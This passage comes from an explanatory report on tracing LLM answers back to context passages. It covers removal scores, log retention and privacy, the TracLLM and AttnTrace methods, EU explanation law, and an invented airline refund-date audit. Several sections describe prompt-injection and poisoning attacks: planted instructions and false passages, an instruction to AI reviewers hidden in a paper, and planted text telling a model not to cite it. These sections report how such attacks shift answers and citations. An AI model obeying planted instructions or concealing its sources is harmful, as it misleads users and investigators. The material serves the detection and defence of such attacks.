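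On the logarithmic scale used for removal scores, that is a difference of 0.06, or three times the leave-one-out score of 0.02 for each copy of the repeated date. Yuan and colleagues chose a point where the two runs split, so most tokens probably vary less. Still, an auditor should first rescore the unchanged input several times, with different batch sizes if possible. A removal score smaller than the variation between those runs is not evidence that a passage mattered.

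Rescoring can also be used to check whether the log is right. Karvonen and colleagues run the recorded prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, regenerate the random numbers from the seed, and see which token the copy would have picked at each position. More than 98% of tokens match when the provider ran the model as claimed. When a token doesn't match, they measure how far its total falls below that of the copy's choice. Within 300 tokens, these differences almost perfectly separated the full model's answers from those of a version compressed to four bits. The team tested wrong settings and compressed models but not incomplete contexts. A log with a missing passage would presumably also produce many mismatches.

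Both uses need probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, and many providers don't return them. Without them, the auditor has to repeat the run and compare wordings, as MExGen does. Repetition is also the only way to measure a total effect. In either case, the auditor needs many runs with the passage and many without it, because a single changed answer could come from removing the passage or from a busier server.

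### Privacy and retention

Privacy is usually a bigger obstacle to keeping a full log than storage space. At four bytes per token, the traveller's 3,500 tokens take up only 14 kilobytes, but the log would contain her messages, her home town and whatever the tools returned about her booking. If an assistant searches a mailbox, its log will also contain messages from people who never used the assistant.

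Data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, while other laws require some organisations to keep logs. OpenAI's 30-day default protects the traveller's privacy but deletes evidence she may need later. Keeping the text behind each summary is especially awkward because it means keeping everything that compaction removed from the conversation.

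A provider can keep less of the record, but each way of doing so rules out some later test. Replacing names with placeholders changes the tokens, so rescoring would measure a different input. A log can refer to a numbered version of the fare conditions instead of copying them, but only if the airline keeps its old versions. A provider could compute attribution scores immediately and then delete the text, but nobody could later test what would have happened with four passages instead of three. It could also keep only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the record. The hash can confirm that someone else's copy is unaltered, but it can't restore a record that everyone has deleted.

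Exactly repeating an answer from an ordinary server would require even more data. The provider would have to record the batch size at every step. If the experts also had limited capacity, it would have to store the tokens of other users' conversations as well to reproduce the traveller's answer.

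## Using attributions in investigations and in explanations to the people affected

When an airline's assistant gives a traveller the wrong refund date, the airline needs to find the text that led to the error, and the traveller needs an explanation she can understand and dispute. Attribution can help with both, but an investigator can test an attribution before acting on it, while the traveller usually cannot check the explanation she is given.

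### Finding the passage behind a bad answer

In 2024, Google's AI search suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its context included a joke from Reddit. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) use this case in *TracLLM* to show why developers need to trace bad answers back to their sources in long contexts. An outdated page can also cause a bad answer, as can text that an attacker has planted.

TracLLM searches for the K passages that contributed most to an answer. K is five in most of the tests.

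1. Split the passages into halves, and keep halving until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the answer.
3. Keep the K highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
4. Halve every remaining group that has more than one passage, and return to step 2 until only single passages remain.

With 200 passages, the search starts with eight groups of 25, never scores more than ten groups at once, and finishes in at most six rounds.

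TracLLM scores each group in three ways and uses the highest result. It gives the model the group on its own, removes the group from the context, and estimates a Shapley value from 20 random orderings. For the Shapley value, it averages only the largest fifth of the gains, because a group's gain can depend on what is already in the context, and an average over all orderings would dilute its score. For example, if the answer is that Alice is taller than Charlie, the fact that Bob is taller than Charlie adds much more once the context says that Alice is taller than Bob.

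This rule helps to find inputs that may have influenced the output, but the scores are no longer shares of the total effect. Each copy of the repeated date would score 0.78 instead of 0.40, so the two scores would add up to nearly twice the total effect.

The same research group later developed a faster method, which Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, base on attention weights:

1. Choose 40% of the passages at random.
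2. Give the model the instruction, these passages and the recorded answer. For each token in the passages, average the attention that the answer pays to it over all layers and heads.
3. Score each passage by the average of its five highest-weighted tokens.
4. Repeat this 30 times, add up each passage's scores and divide by 30.

Step 3 ignores most of a passage because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. Step 4 makes the ranking depend partly on chance. A passage scores nothing in rounds that leave it out, so one that happens to be included in 15 rounds scores a quarter more than an equally important one included in 12.

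Both papers tested Llama-3.1-8B with planted text that made it give a chosen wrong answer. In one test, the same instruction appeared five times in documents averaging about 11,000 words. In another, the researchers added five false passages per question to a collection, and the model read the 50 best matches. Every method returned five passages. Precision is the share of those five that contained planted text, and the times are per answer.

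| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Seconds | Precision, false passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

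Giving the model one passage at a time worked about as well as TracLLM because each planted text could produce the wrong answer alone, and it took roughly a hundredth of the time. In a test on GPT-4o-mini where attacks needed two texts together, it found only 14% of the planted instructions, while TracLLM found 95%. AttnTrace found 98% in a similar test. When attackers split an instruction into four pieces, AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the pieces.

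AttnTrace also found an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a research paper that GPT-4o-mini had recommended for acceptance. It searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the segment containing the instruction first.

Both methods always return K passages, even if fewer are responsible. In tests with three planted false passages, AttnTrace found 99% of them, but its precision was only 0.59 because at least two of the five passages it returned were not planted. An investigator should therefore treat the returned passages as candidates and test them by rerunning the model without them.

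Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-5. They couldn't read its attention weights, so they used Llama-3.1-8B to choose the suspect passages. GPT-5 gave the planted answer in 60% of cases before they removed the five suspect passages and in none afterwards. The rerun is much better evidence of a cause than the attention scores, although it tests the five passages as a group.

### Several passages with the same false claim

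Leave-one-out did badly in these tests for the same reason as with the repeated date. Copies also split attention between them. If five tokens have identical keys, an attention head must give them equal weights, so none can have more than 0.2. AttnTrace reduces this problem by leaving out passages at random. With five copies and a 40% sample, each round includes two copies on average, so each copy gets a larger share of the attention.

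An attacker may plant more than K copies of an instruction. Removing five of ten would probably leave the answer unchanged, which could wrongly suggest that those five were harmless. TracLLM therefore removes the suspected passages, checks whether the answer persists, and searches again if it does. With ten planted instructions, the process took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the passages containing planted text. Removing everything it found reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

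Planted text is easier to trace than most ordinary mistakes. TracLLM's rankings were much less dependable when Trinh and colleagues tested it with facts that the model had also learned in training. An investigator tracing an ordinary mistake should expect results less dependable than those for planted text but more dependable than those in these tests.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both create rights to an explanation. Most of the AI Act's duties on logging and explanation cover high-risk systems. These include the uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act has four relevant articles:

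| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period |
| 26 | Organisations that use these systems must do the same, and must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them |
| 86 | If a decision based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system significantly harms someone's health, safety or rights in their view, they can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

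Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 19 and 26. The National Law Review reports that the date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, gives a 12-month delay for AI in regulated products, which moves their date to 2 August 2028.

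Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the postponement may not cover it. Article 113 sets the dates, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the text of the Act.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case on its meaning is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

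A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual check had found the opposite.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the woman who had been profiled had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Having a complicated system doesn't excuse an organisation from this duty. For profiling of this kind, the national court could accept an explanation of how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

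If an organisation claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in advance for all such cases.

None of these rules specifies how to attribute an output to text in a model's context. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but doesn't list the assembled context, the retrieved passages or the random seed. A log could therefore probably comply without containing enough information to run a removal test. Article 86 doesn't specify whether the "main elements" of a decision include the passages that influenced it. The judgment concerns credit scoring and doesn't cover removal tests, attention scores or a model's own account of its reasons.

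Still, the words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible explanation isn't enough if it doesn't match what the system did. Explaining how different data would have changed the result is similar to a removal test, and has the same problem with redundancy. If an applicant's address and employer would each be enough for a refusal, changing either one alone wouldn't change the result. Telling her this would be accurate, but misleading unless she was also told that changing both would change it.

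### An audit of the refund date

The travel assistant is probably not high-risk, since answering questions about refunds isn't one of the uses in Annex III. But the airline may still want to know why the traveller got the wrong date. Suppose its auditor has the full log and can run the same version of the model and see its token probabilities. As before, the details are invented.

The auditor starts with the logged tokens. They include the fare conditions and the help page, both giving 12 May, but not the spring sale notice. The strongest sentence this permits is:

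> When the model wrote the date, its context included two passages giving 12 May and did not include the spring sale notice.

The auditor then rescores the recorded reply with only the traveller's question in the context. The probability of "12 May" is 0.01, and it stays at 0.01 when unrelated text of the original length fills the context. Memory alone is therefore a poor explanation:

> With only the question in its context, the model was very unlikely to give this date.

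Before removing any passages, the auditor rescores the unchanged context ten times and gets probabilities between 0.87 and 0.92. Removing either date passage alone gives 0.88, which is within that range:

> Removing either passage alone made no measurable difference to the probability of the date.

An auditor who stopped here might wrongly clear both passages. Removing them together lowers the probability to 0.10:

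Removing both passages lowered the probability of the date from about 0.90 to 0.10, so the answer depended on having at least one of them.

Removing two passages also changes the length and subject matter of the context, so the auditor puts them back and changes the date in both to 19 May. The model now answers "19 May" in 47 of 50 runs. The date in the reply therefore depends on the date in the passages, but the test doesn't show which passage the model used.

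The remaining 0.10 is higher than the 0.01 from the question alone, so the auditor looks at the earlier turns. None of them mentions a refund deadline, but one gives the departure date, 26 May. Removing that as well lowers the probability to 0.02. The model may have been guessing a deadline two weeks before departure, though the test can't confirm this. Removing only the traveller's remark about the spring sale leaves the probability at 0.90.

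The date passages entered the context after the last of these turns, and in this example the model wrote no reasoning before its reply. No earlier output could have passed on the date from them. In a longer conversation, the auditor might need a recursive method such as the one Tang and colleagues developed, followed by reruns of the turns it identified. Here, the auditor can write:

> No earlier turn contains the refund deadline, and removing the customer's remark about the sale made no measurable difference.

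The reply also showed the traveller a link to the help page. That page gives the date in the reply, but its deadline is for ordinary tickets. It doesn't support what the assistant told this traveller about her sale ticket. The citation could also have pointed to the fare conditions, and as the tests with planted words showed, a citation can move without any change in the answer. The strongest sentence is:

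> The cited page was in the context and gives this date for ordinary tickets, but the tests do not show whether the model took the date from this page or from the fare conditions.

These results explain where 12 May came from, but not why the reply was wrong for this traveller. The auditor therefore uses the recorded ranking to add the fourth passage, the sale notice, and has the model answer 50 times with each context. With three passages, it gives 12 May 48 times. With four, it gives 5 May 42 times:

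> If the software had included the fourth-ranked passage, the model would usually have given the correct deadline.

The traveller needs a shorter account than this. The airline could tell her:

> The assistant gave you the deadline for ordinary tickets. You bought yours in the spring sale, so your deadline was 5 May. Our search left out the notice with this deadline. In our tests, the assistant usually gave the right date when we included the notice.

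This tells her what went wrong and gives her a reason to dispute a refusal, without asking her to interpret a probability.

### What each level of access permits

An outside investigator may have much less access than the airline's auditor. Each row below adds to the tests available in the row above:

| Access | Tests it allows | Example of the strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | Check support, find where a fact first appears, and look for likely sources with a different model | "The help page gives this date for ordinary tickets" |
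| Text-only interface | Change the input and compare new answers | "Without both passages, the model gave a different date in 46 of 50 runs" |
| Token probabilities for supplied text | Rescore the recorded answer after removing passages | "Removing both passages lowered the probability of this date from 0.90 to 0.10" |
| Full weights | Read and change attention weights and internal features | "Disabling these heads stopped the model from copying the date" |

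Every row after the first also requires the assembled context. If investigators have only a text interface, the provider may have changed the model since the original answer, so they should name the version they tested when they make the claim.

Like MExGen, TracLLM can work through a text-only interface by comparing answers. In a test on GPT-4o-mini with three planted instructions, it found 90% of the affected passages. An investigator who has only a transcript can use an open model as a stand-in, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-5. But the attention weights then come from the stand-in, so without rerunning the original model, the investigator can only say that another model attended most to the identified passages.

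Even full access to the model's weights wouldn't justify saying that the model used only the help page, because the reply also depends on the weights and the rest of the context.

### Whether support is enough

Most people who ask when their refund period ends need the right date and a page that confirms it. If the model remembered the date from training and then cited a correct page, they lose nothing. They can open the page to check whether it supports the answer, and the result of that check stays the same when the provider updates the model. Removal tests require access that users rarely have, and can give a low score to a page that supports the answer.

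The case for checking only whether a source supports the answer is much weaker when the answer is wrong. In the earlier merger example, the developer couldn't use such a check to find which article the model had misread. The glue suggestion would even pass the check, because the joke did recommend glue. A reader who opened the source would probably recognise the joke, but an automatic check might not detect it.

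An attacker who plants false claims to change a model's answer can also manipulate its citations. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the passages that led to an answer based on planted false claims. On one set of questions, 88% of the passages it named were planted. The share fell to 50% when each planted passage also included an instruction not to cite it. A user who relied on the model's own citations would therefore be more likely to miss the source when an attacker had tried to hide it.

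Checking whether the source supports each sentence can miss bias entirely. Suppose a model summarises job applications and mentions career gaps for women but not for men. Every sentence may be accurate and have a source in the application. The employer could find the problem only by changing the applicant's apparent sex and comparing the summaries, which tests whether apparent sex affects the output.

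For routine questions, users can reasonably rely on a source's support for the answer, provided that someone checks it. An organisation that makes decisions about people, or that has to investigate attacks, also needs to be able to test which inputs caused an output. It could limit these tests to complaints, suspected attacks and a random sample, but it would have to keep the logs for every answer because it can't know in advance which ones people will dispute.
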